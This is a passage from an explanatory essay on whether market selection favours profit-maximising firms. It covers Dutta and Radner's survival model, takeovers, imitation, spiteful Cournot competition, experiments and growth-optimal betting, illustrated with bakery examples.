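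This caution comes entirely from the threat of failure, not from a dislike of risk. Dutta and Radner's investors care only about average returns, and would be indifferent between a sure million and an even chance of two million or nothing. *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game* had already used this idea in 1966. It starts with a firm that wants to pay the best possible dividends before ruin, and derives the firm's attitude to risk from the solution to that problem.

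In Dutta and Radner's model, the owner of a struggling firm has more to lose from each dollar than the owner of a healthy one, because a dollar is worth $4.20 when the firm has almost no cash left. People often say instead that the owners of struggling firms gamble because they have little left to lose. The model differs mainly because its firm has no lenders, so the owner bears the losses and cannot gamble with a bank's money.

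### How long "eventually" is

A firm that is certain to fail may still last a very long time. The bakery chain's earnings are erratic, and a steadier business would last much longer under the same kind of policy. The firms in the next table all have average earnings of 1 million a year and a discount rate of 10 per cent, and differ only in how much their earnings vary. Each firm uses its own best barrier and starts at it.

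| Standard deviation of yearly earnings | Barrier | Expected life | Still trading after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.74 million | 27.5 years | 2% |
| 1 million | 2.82 million | 137 years | 48% |
| 0.5 million | 1.08 million | 678 years | 86% |

The steadiest firm holds the smallest reserve but lasts by far the longest. As the variance falls, a firm's expected life approaches $2m^2/(r^2s)$, so halving the standard deviation makes a steady firm last about four times as long.

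Among businesses like the first, withdrawals would cause about half of the profit-maximisers to fail within 20 years. Among businesses like the third, the effect would be small. A profit-maximiser would have an 86 per cent chance of lasting a century, while a firm whose owner instead took half a million a year would have a 98.6 per cent chance of lasting forever. An industry that began with equal numbers of both types would still be almost half profit-maximisers after a hundred years. Dutta and Radner's conclusion about the very long run is correct within their model, but in steady trades it is little help in working out which firms exist at any particular time.

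Investors' patience also makes a large difference. Bodnariu and colleagues prove that the barrier falls as the discount rate rises. If the original bakery chain's investors discounted at 5 per cent instead of 10, the barrier would be 8.4 million and the expected life about 121 years. At 20 per cent, the figures would be 3.6 million and 6.5 years. A profit-maximiser with very patient investors may therefore be hard to tell apart from a firm trying to survive.

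### Returns to size

Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns, meaning that an extra dollar of capital always raises the firm's expected yearly earnings by less than the rate of interest, $r$. In the bakery example, extra capital doesn't raise earnings at all, because it sits in a cash box. The main result would still hold if the reserve earned interest at a rate below $r$. If it earned the full rate, keeping money in the firm would cost the investors nothing, and the owner would have no reason to set a barrier.

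Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, points out that without decreasing returns, maximum profit is either infinite or zero. If every dollar in the firm grows faster than investors discount the future, the owner can always do better by waiting another year, and no best time to withdraw exists. If every dollar grows more slowly, the money should never have gone into the firm. (An investor who stakes a fixed share of wealth on each bet has constant returns, and needs a different theory.)

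Radner also found that a profit-maximising firm can survive forever if there is a legal or practical limit on how fast the owner can take money out, and if expected earnings keep rising as the firm grows. Suppose the limit is 2 million a year. Once the firm is large enough to expect to earn more than that, its capital tends to grow even when the owner withdraws as much as possible, and there is a chance that it will never fall back. The owner does not want this chance of survival and would withdraw money faster if possible. The chance shrinks towards zero as the limit rises.

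### Safe income

The second assumption is that every way of trading carries some risk. Suppose instead that the bakery chain owns a building it could let for a guaranteed $20,000 a year after costs. If the chain's capital approached zero, the owner could shut the shops and live off the rent indefinitely. A profit-maximiser would do this too, because a small permanent income is worth more than nothing, so the chain would never fail. Dutta observes that standard models of saving include at least one safe asset, so people in them can always avoid bankruptcy and usually do.

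A savings account would not have the same effect. The owner could close the shops, bank the remaining capital at 5 per cent and keep the firm nominally alive. But investors who discount at 10 per cent would lose by leaving their money there, so a profit-maximising firm would keep trading and accept the risk of failure. A safe income that does not depend on the firm's remaining capital would save it. Few businesses have one. Even rental income is uncertain, because tenants may not pay and buildings need repairs.

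### Time horizon

The certainty of failure also depends on the firm operating indefinitely. If the owner plans to retire and close it in ten years, the firm only has to survive until then. As the closing date approaches, the reserve protects fewer future withdrawals, so the owner should hold less of it and, on the last day, withdraw whatever remains.

A fixed horizon can also affect the timing of owners' investments. *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026) models shareholders who can add money to the firm at a cost that changes over time. If they expect new money to become more expensive, they may add some while the firm still has cash.

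### Rescue at zero

Dutta and Radner assume that the firm closes as soon as its capital runs out, and this may be their most important assumption. *An optimization dichotomy for capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend strategies* (2023) describes what happens if the owners can pay to refill the reserve. Depending on the costs, the best policy is either to put in money every time cash reaches zero, so that the firm never fails, or never to put in any and let the firm fail. Arne Løkka and Mihail Zervos first found this all-or-nothing pattern.

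The first case can easily arise, as the bakery example shows. A dollar of capital is worth $4.20 to a chain on the edge of failure, so a profit-maximiser will rescue it as long as each new dollar costs less than $4.20 to raise. If lawyers and bankers instead charge a single large fee, the owner will pay them up to about $4.26 million to refill the reserve, which is the chain's value at the barrier minus the capital needed to reach it. Ordinary fees are far lower. For a chain with sound prospects and owners who can find more money, profit maximisation would lead to repeated rescue rather than certain failure.

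This objection is weaker if new capital takes time to arrive. In *On a model for the efficient operation of a bank*, a bank can raise capital for a fixed fee, but only after a delay. It asks for the money before its reserve is empty, and a bad enough run of losses can still use up the reserve while it waits. Even when the bank operates as efficiently as possible, its capital reaches zero in finite time. After a long run of losses, investors may also doubt that the chain still earns an average of 1 million a year, since they would expect the same losses if the business had got worse. Dutta and Radner leave out such doubts, because everyone in their model knows $m$ and $s$ from the start.

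Courts do not always close a firm the moment it runs out of money. Avanzi, Wong and Zhu (2026), in *Balancing Shareholder Value and Financial Stability under a Reduced-Form Liquidation Model*, study a firm that can trade on below the usual point of insolvency but is more likely to be forced to close as its position gets worse. A barrier is still the best policy for shareholders. Letting the firm trade on raises its value to them but can shorten its life if it starts out with plenty of capital. Banning payouts while reserves are low, as European rules do for insurers, makes the firm last longer but lowers its value. They find that combining the two measures can improve both value and expected life, compared with immediate closure at insolvency.

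Bodnariu and colleagues add the risk that a firm may default after spending too long with low reserves, even if they never reach zero. When the range of low reserves, or danger zone, is small, widening it makes the owner hold a bigger reserve and delay payouts. When the zone is medium-sized, the best policy is to pay out in two separate ranges of reserves. If reserves fall from a healthy level into the lower range, the owner takes out a lump sum and never again lets them grow large enough to leave the danger zone. A profit-maximiser at that point is no longer trying to restore the firm to health and is collecting what it can while the firm lasts.

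## Whether investors, takeovers and imitation restore profit-maximisers

A bakery chain that pays out less than it could may last forever, but only if investors fund it to begin with, and they might refuse. If one owner offers to pay out as much as the business can and another plans to build up a large reserve, investors should fund the first, and the second chain will never open. Dutta and Radner add a market for investment to their model to find out when this objection holds.

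### What a firm can promise its investors

An owner needs money for two things before opening. Some of it goes on legal fees, fittings and other costs that nobody can recover, which economists call sunk costs. The rest becomes the starting reserve. The investors are all alike: they care only about average returns and discount the future at the same rate. The most an owner can promise them per dollar is the firm's profit, $V(y)$, divided by the money they put in, which is the sunk cost $k$ plus the reserve $y$. A firm's potential rate of return is the highest value this ratio can take:

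$$R^* = \max_y \frac{V(y)}{k+y}.$$

Suppose the chain from the earlier examples has sunk costs of $2 million. With a very small reserve, it would probably fail before earning that money back, while the last few dollars of a very large reserve would add little to profit. The best reserve is about $2.8 million, so investors put in about $4.8 million for a profit of $6.7 million, a potential rate of return of about $1.40 per dollar. This is a present value, so a return of $1 per dollar would be enough to give investors their 10 per cent a year.

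The market rate of return is the rate at which owners want to raise exactly as much as investors want to invest. If it is $1.20 per dollar invested, businesses that cannot promise that much get no money. A business whose potential rate is exactly $1.20 gets money only if its owner maximises profit and hands all of it to the investors. The bakery chain can promise 20 cents per dollar more than the market requires, or nearly $1 million in total. A profit-maximising owner would take this slack as personal income, but an owner who cares about survival can leave it in the firm.

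Dutta and Radner describe one way to do this. The owner keeps accounts for an imaginary twin of the chain that follows the profit-maximising payout barrier. Whenever the twin would pay out a dollar, the real chain pays its investors about 86 cents and keeps 14. The owner takes nothing, and the investors still get their $1.20. If the twin fails before it has paid anything out, the real chain fails with it. Usually, though, the real chain has saved a reserve by the time the twin fails, and the owner can start to withdraw money at a steady rate below average earnings. If the owner withdraws half a million a year, the chain has about a 43 per cent chance of never failing, whereas under a profit-maximising owner it would be certain to fail eventually.

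Dutta and Radner do not know which policy gives the best chance of survival while paying investors the market rate, so other policies might do better. The owner in their model also makes a considerable sacrifice, because the twin may last for decades. Slack allows an owner to choose survival, but the result also requires that some owners want to.

### When owners have slack

Dutta and Radner prove that some funded firms will have slack if businesses differ enough in quality that very few share the highest potential rate of return. The best firms can then use only part of the money available. The rest goes to weaker firms, and the weakest one that still gets funded sets the market rate. If there were enough firms with the highest potential return to use all the money, their owners would bid the market rate up to that return, and every funded firm would have to maximise profit.

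Slack also exists without sunk costs, even when all firms are identical. The bakery chain's potential rate is then $4.20, the amount the first dollar of reserve adds to profit. But a chain can pay that rate only on a tiny reserve. Owners would seek almost no money at $4.20, so investors would have plenty left over and the market rate would have to fall. If it fell to $1.50, each chain would raise about $2.5 million and make a profit of $6.3 million, but owe its investors only $3.8 million.

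Dutta and Radner think it realistic to assume that one of these conditions holds. Differences in quality are more plausible, since nearly every business spends something it cannot recover. However, these differences guarantee only that some slack exists. If the market rate were $1.39 and the chain's potential rate $1.40, the owner could keep back less than a cent of each dollar withdrawn, and the chance of never failing would drop from 43 per cent to about 5 per cent.

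### How long-lived firms accumulate

Firms in an economy start at different times, so Dutta and Radner next let an identical batch of new owners and investors arrive each year. If an average of $I$ firms in each batch will never fail, these firms accumulate to about $It$ after $t$ years.

Profit-maximisers do leave. In a shop where ten customers arrive each hour and stay for half an hour on average, there will be about five customers at a time, however long the shop has been open. The same reasoning, known as Little's theorem, applies to firms. If $n$ profit-maximisers start each year and last $L$ years on average, their number fluctuates around $nL$. The ratio of profit-maximisers to firms that never fail is therefore roughly

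$$\frac{nL}{It},$$

which tends to zero as time passes.

How long this takes depends on the share of new owners who maximise profit. Suppose a hundred bakery chains start each year, the market rate is $1.20, and the survival-minded owners use the policy with the imaginary twin. A profit-maximising chain would start with a reserve of about $3.5 million and last about 26 years on average. If half the new owners are profit-maximisers, their chains will never number much more than 1,300, and firms that never fail will outnumber them within about 60 years. If 95 of the hundred are profit-maximisers, this will take about 1,100 years.

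The calculation also assumes that the number of firms can grow without limit and that each new batch has the same prospects as the first. In a town that already had thousands of bakeries, another hundred would not earn as much as the first hundred did. Dutta and Radner leave out competition for customers, though they mention preliminary work on it. That work suggests that under such competition, profit-maximisers are certain neither to outlast other firms nor to fail.

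### Investors who forecast well or badly

Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) also adds investors to a model of competing firms. It finds that if every investor forecasts correctly, firms that do not maximise profit get no money and never open, so the market has none to drive out. Unlike Dutta and Radner's model, this one has no risk, but the more important difference is that firms have constant returns to scale and each technology has at least one owner who uses it to maximise profit. That owner can use any amount of money equally well, so investors have no reason to fund anyone less profitable. In Dutta and Radner's model, the best firm soon has all the money it can use well.

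The result changes if some investors make mistakes. Blume and Easley describe an economy with three technologies, in which the third produces only four-fifths as much as the second from the same inputs. One careless investor always puts 87.5 per cent of their savings into the first technology and the rest into the third. The other investor never funds the third, and expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. Unless this other investor starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth, the careless one keeps a substantial share indefinitely, and the firm using the third technology stays open.

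This happens because the sensible investor's forecasts are right only when the careless one has no wealth. Otherwise, the sensible investor can put too little into the first technology. Its product then becomes scarce and expensive, which benefits the careless investor, who has most of their money there. Blume and Easley chose the sensible investor's rule to produce this outcome, and say that other rules can lead to an efficient economy. An investor who could predict everyone else's errors would also do better, but they consider that too much to expect. The example shows that investors can fail to discipline firms, but not how often this happens.

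### Rescue after a crisis

Investors could also save profit-maximisers by refinancing them. In an extended version of Dutta and Radner's model, the owner of a firm that runs out of capital compares the firm's value after refinancing, minus the cost of raising the money, with the scrap value of its assets. A profit-maximiser keeps running out of capital, so it would need refinancing infinitely many times, and Dutta and Radner reply that each round may cost more than the last.

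Their argument depends on the cost of raising each new dollar going up. If that cost stays constant, the all-or-nothing pattern that Løkka and Zervos found still holds, and an owner who rescues the firm once should keep rescuing it. *Optimization of capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend payments* (Guérin, Mata and colleagues, 2026) extends this pattern to firms whose prospects and payout limits vary with their size.

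Costs could also rise so slowly that the firm lasts a very long time. Suppose the bakery chain pays $1 million in fees for its first rescue, and the fee rises 10 per cent with each later one. The fee passes $4.26 million, the most a profit-maximiser would pay, at the seventeenth crisis, typically more than two centuries after the chain opened. Real costs may not rise steadily. *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* reviews research finding that investors react less badly to new share issues when the economy is expanding, and that issuers have to offer larger discounts when economic policy is uncertain. Costs that follow the economy will fall as well as rise. An owner who expects rescues to become more expensive also has a reason to hold a bigger reserve, which makes crises rarer.

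Dutta and Radner give another reason investors might let a manager fail even when a rescue would be cheap. Shareholders often cannot tell whether losses come from bad luck or bad management, so they may agree in advance to dismiss the manager if losses reach a set amount. In earlier work, Dutta and Radner found that such an arrangement is nearly efficient for both sides if they are patient. A manager who maximises profit under it will eventually lose the job, though the firm may continue under someone else.

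### Takeover of firms that hoard

A chain that lasts will usually build up cash, which may attract buyers. Suppose a chain has a reserve of $20 million and pays out $500,000 a year. The payouts its shareholders can expect are worth about $5 million today. A buyer could withdraw $14.3 million from the reserve at once and run the chain for profit with the rest, and the chain would then be worth another $10 million.

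Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model but discuss what they cost. A buyer has to acquire a large block of shares, may have to fight for votes, and may lose the knowledge and organisation that would leave with the existing managers. Dutta and Radner argue that high enough costs would prevent takeovers, while moderate costs would limit hoarding without ending it.

In the very long run, however, a fixed takeover cost does not protect a chain, because a surviving chain's reserve tends to grow without limit, and so does the gain from buying it. Holding the reserve just below the level that would attract a buyer does not help either, since a chain with any ceiling on its reserve is certain to fail eventually. A chain with outside shareholders can therefore last forever only if the cost of a takeover grows with its reserve, or if nobody can force a sale, perhaps because a family or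 a charitable foundation controls the votes.

Hostile takeovers have historically been uncommon. The economist Michael Jensen pointed out that only 40 of the 3,300 takeover transactions in the United States in 1986 were hostile tender offers, made directly to shareholders against the managers' wishes, and even that was a record. The threat of a takeover may still influence managers who never face one.

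Oprea (2008), in *Free Cash Flow and Takeover Threats*, tested the effect of takeover threats in a laboratory. One participant managed a firm with random earnings and decided each period how much cash to withdraw and how to split it with a second participant, the investor. The firm closed if its cash fell below zero. In some sessions, the investor could sell the firm at a fixed price at any time, which removed the manager. Oprea found that this threat made managers of high-earning firms keep less for themselves, but had no such effect in low-earning firms. There, managers paid out cash before the reserve reached the level at which payouts become optimal, possibly to convince investors of their goodwill. The threat therefore moved low-earning firms away from profit maximisation and made them more likely to fail.

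### Copying the best firm

Slack depends partly on differences between firms, which imitation reduces. If every owner could copy the most productive chain, none would have an advantage to use for survival. Dutta and Radner reply that copying takes time. If anyone can adopt the best technology after $h$ years, firms still differ until then, so some owners can promise more than the market rate. Some of these owners may choose survival, while those who maximise profit still fail in the end.

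The exception is when owners can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, and opening a firm involves sunk costs. The copies can then use all the money investors have, so the market rate rises to the highest potential rate of return, and no investor who wants profit will fund a firm run for any other purpose. Dutta and Radner say this is the only case in which the market selection argument holds. Even in this case, each profit-maximiser eventually fails and new copies replace it.

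In practice, a very short delay may be almost the same as none. The proof holds for any slack, however small, but a firm's chance of survival depends on how much it has. If an owner could keep back only a tenth of a cent from each dollar withdrawn, the bakery chain would have well under a 1 per cent chance of lasting forever. Such firms would still accumulate, but so slowly that profit-maximisers could remain the majority for thousands of years.

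A firm can also copy a rival's technology without copying its aim. Competition can improve how firms are run without closing any of them, as *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) finds among American car dealers. But an owner's wish for the firm to survive is not a mistake, so competition from a better-run rival would not correct it.

### Counting firms and counting wealth

Dutta and Radner's result is about the number of firms, so a corner shop counts as much as a national chain. Weighting firms by the capital they hold would favour the survivors even more, because a profit-maximiser never holds more than its payout barrier, while a lasting firm's reserve tends to grow. But that weighting leaves out the money that owners and investors have already withdrawn and can invest elsewhere.

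Suppose two bakery chains each start with $5.74 million. One maximises profit, and the other pays out $500,000 a year. Investors in both reinvest everything they receive at 10 per cent. After 30 years, the profit-maximising chain has probably failed, but its investors have about $200 million on average. The other chain is probably still trading, but its investors have only about $85 million and its own reserve averages less than $20 million.

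The split is similar in Dutta and Sundaram's model, where cautious agents are the majority but those who maximise gain hold at least half the wealth. Agents know in advance what will bankrupt them, and how each one fares in an encounter depends on both sides' strategies and wealth. The two groups differ only in their objectives. Each group's share of the population stays above some minimum, whereas the share of profit-maximisers in Dutta and Radner's model falls to zero.

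The agents who maximise gain are outnumbered by the cautious agents but hold at least half the wealth, so they must be richer on average. If they made up a tenth of the population and held four-fifths of the wealth, their average wealth would be 36 times that of the cautious agents. "Profit" in this model means the expected gain from a single encounter, so these agents are not profit-maximisers in Dutta and Radner's sense.

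Economists who want to predict prices or total output should give more weight to firms with more capital, because those firms produce more. Friedman wanted a theory that predicts well, so for his purpose a few rich profit-maximisers may matter more than many small firms that are trying to survive. Counting every firm equally makes sense when the aim is to describe the typical firm.

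## Surviving by harming rivals more than oneself

In Dutta and Radner's model, an owner who wants the firm to last can only look after its own reserve. Schaffer studied firms with market power, which can also outlast their rivals by harming them. Biologists call this spite. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, take the term from the biologist William Hamilton, who used it for accepting a loss to inflict a bigger one. The term implies no malice, and a firm may behave this way out of habit or by mistake.

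As in the debate over Friedman's claim, a maximiser here is a firm that earns as much as it can, but now given what its rivals are doing.

### Two bakeries

Suppose a town has two large bakeries that sell identical bread by the pallet. The price of a pallet in dollars is 100 minus the number of pallets the two bake each day, and each pallet costs $10 to make. If both bake 30, the price is $40 and each bakery earns $900 a day before rent. Neither can earn more by changing its own output, so both are maximisers. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium.

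Now one bakery raises its output to 36, and the price drops to $34. The bakery loses $6 on each of its first 30 pallets, or $180, but makes $144 on the extra six, so it earns $864, which is $36 less than before. Its rival also loses $180 but has no extra sales, so it earns $720. If the rent is $800 a day, the first bakery stays open and the rival runs out of money. The rival cannot save itself by changing its output, because the most it can earn while the first bakery makes 36 pallets is $729.

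Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006) point out in *Economic Darwinism* that a profit-maximising firm loses very little by producing slightly more, because its profit curve is nearly flat at the top. Its rivals, however, bear the full effect of the lower price. One extra pallet costs the bakery that makes it $1 and the other bakery $30.

The gap between the two can grow further. If one bakery bakes $x$ pallets and the other $y$, the first earns more than the second by

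$$(90-x-y)(x-y) = x(90-x) - y(90-y).$$

The first bakery controls only the term $x(90-x)$, which is largest when $x$ is 45. A bakery that makes 45 pallets therefore never earns less than its rival, however many the rival makes. When both make 45, the price is $10, which is what a pallet costs to make, so neither bakery makes a profit.

Neither bakery can earn more than its rival by changing its output from this position. A bakery that cuts its output to 40 pallets earns $200 while its rival earns $225, and one that raises it to 50 loses $250 while its rival loses $225. A bakery that cared about its own earnings would cut back to 22.5 pallets and make about $506 a day, even though its rival would then make twice as much.

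### Stability in a small population

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, a different strategy adopted by a few individuals cannot spread. The usual definition, from John Maynard Smith, assumes a population so large that one individual who deviates has no noticeable effect on the rest. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to small populations, where such an individual does affect the others.

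Suppose every firm in an industry follows strategy $s$ and one of them switches to $s'$. Strategy $s$ is stable if, for every possible $s'$,

$$\Pi(s' \mid s,\dots,s) \le \Pi(s \mid s',s,\dots,s).$$

The left side is what the firm that switched earns when all its rivals play $s$. The right side is what one of those rivals earns when it faces one firm playing $s'$. Subtracting the right side from the left gives the switching firm's relative payoff, which is never above zero under this condition and equals zero if the firm returns to $s$. A stable strategy therefore maximises relative payoff when everyone else uses it. The condition does not include what the firm earned before it switched, so a switch that loses the firm money still raises its relative payoff if its rivals lose more.

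In the bakery example, the stable output is also the one a firm would choose if it ignored its own effect on the price. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, show that the same match occurs whenever each player's payoff depends on its own action and on the total of everyone's actions, and a higher total weakens the incentive to add to it. A firm that "feels small" in this way produces more than is best for its own profit, but because it is large enough to lower the price, it harms its rivals more than itself. Their examples include a shared resource such as a fishing ground. Self-interested users already take too much from it, and the stable strategy is to take even more, until nobody gains anything.

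The stable price can stay above cost. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen describe firms that set prices for similar but not identical products, which cost nothing to make. Two firms that each maximise their own profit charge 0.80, but if they are judged on profit relative to each other, the stable price falls to 0.67 and both earn about 7 per cent less. When firms compete on price with identical products, spite makes no difference, because ordinary undercutting already brings the price down to cost, as Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008) show in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*.

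In the town with two bakeries, bread sells at cost, and each bakery could earn $506 a day more by changing what it does. An economist visiting the town might wrongly conclude from the price that competition had produced maximisers, as Enke expected it to among many firms. The stable output best protects a bakery against being outlasted by its rival, but it gives the bakery no chance of surviving forever, because a firm that only breaks even on average eventually fails.

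### Copying the most successful firm

Firms can arrive at the same result without any firm closing. In *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996), firms copy the output of whichever firm did best in the previous period, and occasionally try a random amount. "Walrasian", after the economist Léon Walras, describes firms that treat the market price as given.

Suppose both bakeries make 30 pallets and one happens to try 45. Its earnings fall from $900 to $675, but the other's fall to $450. The second bakery sees that 45 did better and copies it, and now neither earns anything. Later, one of them tries 40 and earns $200, while the other stays at 45 and earns $225. The owners compare their earnings only with each other's, not with their own past earnings, so the bakery that tried 40 goes back to 45 even though it had earned nothing there.

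If both bakeries produce the same amount and it isn't 45, a single experiment with 45 is enough to bring them both to 45, but moving them away from 45 takes at least two experiments at once. If each bakery experiments one day in a hundred, both will do so on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. As experiments become rarer, the firms spend nearly all their time at the competitive output. Alós-Ferrer and Ania find that the time firms take to get there is roughly inversely proportional to how often they experiment, so firms that experiment half as often need about twice as long.

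Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen doubt that imitation describes selection in business well, because a company that fires its manager does not hire a clone of a more successful one. In their model, firms using any strategy may replace the worst performers, and the outcome is the same as with imitation. The proof requires only that newcomers have some chance of adopting the stable strategy. In an industry with many firms and many possible strategies, reaching that outcome could take a very long time.

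### When there are more firms

If more bakeries open in the town, profit-maximising bakeries move closer to the competitive outcome even without spite. Two of them would charge $40 a pallet, nine would charge $19 and 89 would charge $11. The price under Vega Redondo's rule is $10 in every case, so spite lowers the price most when there are few firms.

Adding bakeries in other towns has a different effect. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, considers an economy of $N$ firms divided into separate markets of $n$ firms each, in which everyone compares results with everyone else. If $p$ is the price, $c$ the unit cost and $\varepsilon$ the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent, the stable mark-up is

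$$\frac{p-c}{p} = \frac{1}{n\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the mark-up that maximisers would charge. The second is zero when there is only one market and approaches one as markets multiply. With only one town, its two bakeries would each make 45 pallets. If a second town also has two bakeries, the stable output falls to 33.75 pallets each, and with ten towns it is about 30.5, almost the same as for maximisers. Output falls because a spiteful bakery gets ahead of its neighbour but falls behind bakeries in other towns, which it cannot harm.

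Ireland also asks why a healthy firm elsewhere would copy one that has gone bankrupt. If firms copy only those that cover their costs, spite can go no further than the point where everyone just breaks even. With a rent of $800 a day, bakeries break even at about 32.8 pallets each. In the two-town example, an output of 33.75 would leave every bakery about $41 a day short, so the limit keeps output below that level. With ten towns, the stable output still leaves each bakery about $83 after rent, so the limit has no effect.

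### Laboratory tests of imitation

In *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) tested Vega Redondo's prediction on 45 students at University College London. The students played 60 rounds in fixed groups of three, each as a firm choosing an output between 20 and 40. The price was 120 minus the group's total output, and production cost nothing. Joint profit was highest at 20 each, the Cournot equilibrium was 30 each, and at the competitive output of 40 each, nobody earned anything.

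The students did not know any of this. They saw only 40 numbered actions and, after each round, what everyone in the group had chosen and earned. They received half a penny per point plus £5 for turning up, so they had good reason to want high earnings but got no reward for beating the others.

In eight of the fifteen groups, one student also received a bonus of 50 points every round. In theory, even a tiny advantage like this should overturn the result. A firm with lower fixed costs can earn the most even when it chooses a worse output, and the others then copy it because they mistake its advantage for a good decision, so over the long run the firms could all end up producing the same amount, at any level. In simulations of 60 rounds with frequent experiments, the bonus raised earnings by more than 35 per cent, not counting the bonus itself.

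The students behaved much the same with or without the bonus. Average output was 34.7 with it and 34.1 without it, and earnings were about 40 per cent below the Cournot level in both cases. The most common choice was 40, but both averages were closer to the Cournot output than to the competitive one. Apesteguia and colleagues found no noticeable trend over the 60 rounds, so there is little sign that the groups would have reached the competitive output with more rounds.

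The students could not work out the best response, so they had little to guide them except one another's results. But Apesteguia and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, by Huck, Normann and Oechssler and by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, in which participants had enough information to work out the best response. Those participants settled near the Cournot equilibrium when they had only that information, and competed harder when they could also see their rivals' choices and earnings. These experiments are good evidence that watching rivals makes people compete harder. They are weaker evidence about survival, because no firm in the London experiment could fail.

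### Being known to be aggressive

Spite lowers a firm's own earnings, but being known as aggressive may raise them, because rivals cut their output in response. Suppose the owner of the first bakery tells its manager to treat every pallet sold as worth an extra $22.50, and the second bakery finds out. The manager will now bake a lot whatever the price, so the second bakery does best to cut its output from 30 pallets to 22.5. The first bakery makes 45 and earns about $1,012 a day, compared with $900 before. A spiteful bakery might also make 45 pallets, but if its rival stayed at 30, it would earn only $675.

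Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied how profit-seeking owners choose their managers' incentives. If the managers know each other's incentives, the owners will almost never tell them to maximise profit. When firms compete by choosing quantities, owners reward extra output by more than it adds to earnings. When firms compete on price, owners reward it by less, since a manager known to keep prices high encourages rivals to raise theirs. Sklivas (1987) likewise found that letting owners choose incentives makes competition in quantities fiercer and competition in prices more like collusion.

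When firms compete on quantity and every owner does this, they all earn less. Ireland works through a version based on a model by the economist John Vickers. In the bakery example, each owner would tell the manager to value a pallet at an extra $18. Both bakeries would then make 36 pallets and earn $648, instead of the $900 each would earn if neither owner gave such an instruction. With only two firms, selection on relative payoff favours managers who value a pallet at an extra $45, which leads back to 45 pallets each and no earnings.

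*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a much more general result. In almost every game, a player can gain from having an aim that differs somewhat from its actual payoff, because of how others respond. If more successful types become more common, selection will not remove such aims, and the population will not end up consisting of payoff maximisers. This is a more serious problem for Friedman's claim than spite is, because firms with these aims can do better by his own measure.

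However, this works only if rivals know about the aim or at least suspect it. A bakery that believes its competitor is an ordinary maximiser has no reason to cut its output in advance. An owner may also struggle to convince rivals that the manager's instructions are fixed, since the owner could quietly change them. Heifetz and colleagues find that maximisers need not prevail even when others can observe aims only imperfectly, but a firm gains no such advantage from an aim that nobody can detect.

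### Collusion, entry and monopoly

So far, each bakery has reacted only to present conditions or to the previous day's results. Two owners who expect to face each other for years may do better by cooperating. If they agree to make 22.5 pallets each, both earn about $1,012 a day. If one owner raised output to 45, that owner would earn the same but the other's earnings would halve. The other could respond by making 45 the next day, and then neither would earn anything. This threat may keep both owners to the agreement if they want money. It would not deter an owner who cares only about staying level with the other, because they would be level again after the retaliation.

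Driving a rival out may also be an ordinary investment. A bakery with the town to itself would make 45 pallets and earn $2,025 a day, so a patient owner maximising profit might give up $36 a day for a while to become the only bakery. An observer could not tell this owner from a spiteful one by looking at output. The investment is worthwhile only if no new bakery opens soon afterwards. If one does, it may have a full reserve, while the older bakery has used up part of its own driving out the first rival.

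Once a firm has no rivals, its relative payoff no longer matters. With a rent of $800 a day, the only bakery in town stays open at any output between 10 and 80 pallets, so its owner could badly misjudge what people will pay for bread without ever having to discover the mistake.

*Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) models a monopolist that buys its materials in advance, using its own forecasts of demand and costs. Leoni measures the monopolist's error as the ratio of the true probability of everything that has happened so far to the probability the monopolist gave it. The higher this ratio, the less the monopolist earns in the long run, but its earnings stay above zero as long as the ratio remains finite.

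A constant error is enough to violate that condition. If a monopolist always puts the chance of a good year at 50 per cent when it is really 60, the ratio eventually grows without limit. The result therefore applies to a firm whose errors fade, but not to one that repeats the same mistake forever. However, the model has no fixed costs, so even a monopolist with tiny earnings can keep trading.

Competition removes this protection. Leoni also considers a market where other firms can enter at the start and compete with the monopolist by choosing how much to produce. If at least one of them learns to forecast accurately and the monopolist does not, the monopolist's earnings almost certainly fall towards zero. An entry cost would keep the better forecaster out only if it were at least as large as the monopolist's entire discounted profit.

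## Surviving as a share of total wealth

Once a bakery has enough capital, another dollar stops raising its earnings. Investors rarely reach that point. Someone with $10 million can buy the same shares as someone with $10,000 and earn the same percentage return, so investors' wealth compounds. For an investor, surviving means keeping a share of total wealth, and an investor whose share tends to zero is said to vanish.

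### Average wealth and typical wealth

Suppose a gambler, like the thousand gambling firms, can bet repeatedly at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Betting everything every time gives the highest expected wealth, which after 20 bets is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, times the stake. But the gambler has money left only after winning all 20 bets, which multiplies the stake by about a million. The chance of that is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000.

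Now suppose the gambler always bets a fraction $f$ of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, in whatever order they come. Over a long series, about 60 per cent of bets win, so the long-run growth rate is

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest when $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$. A gambler who bets 20 per cent of their wealth each time grows it by about 2 per cent a bet. The next table shows what happens to $1 over 100 bets. "Typical" means the result with exactly 60 wins.

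| Share of wealth bet each time | Average wealth after 100 bets | Typical wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | nothing |

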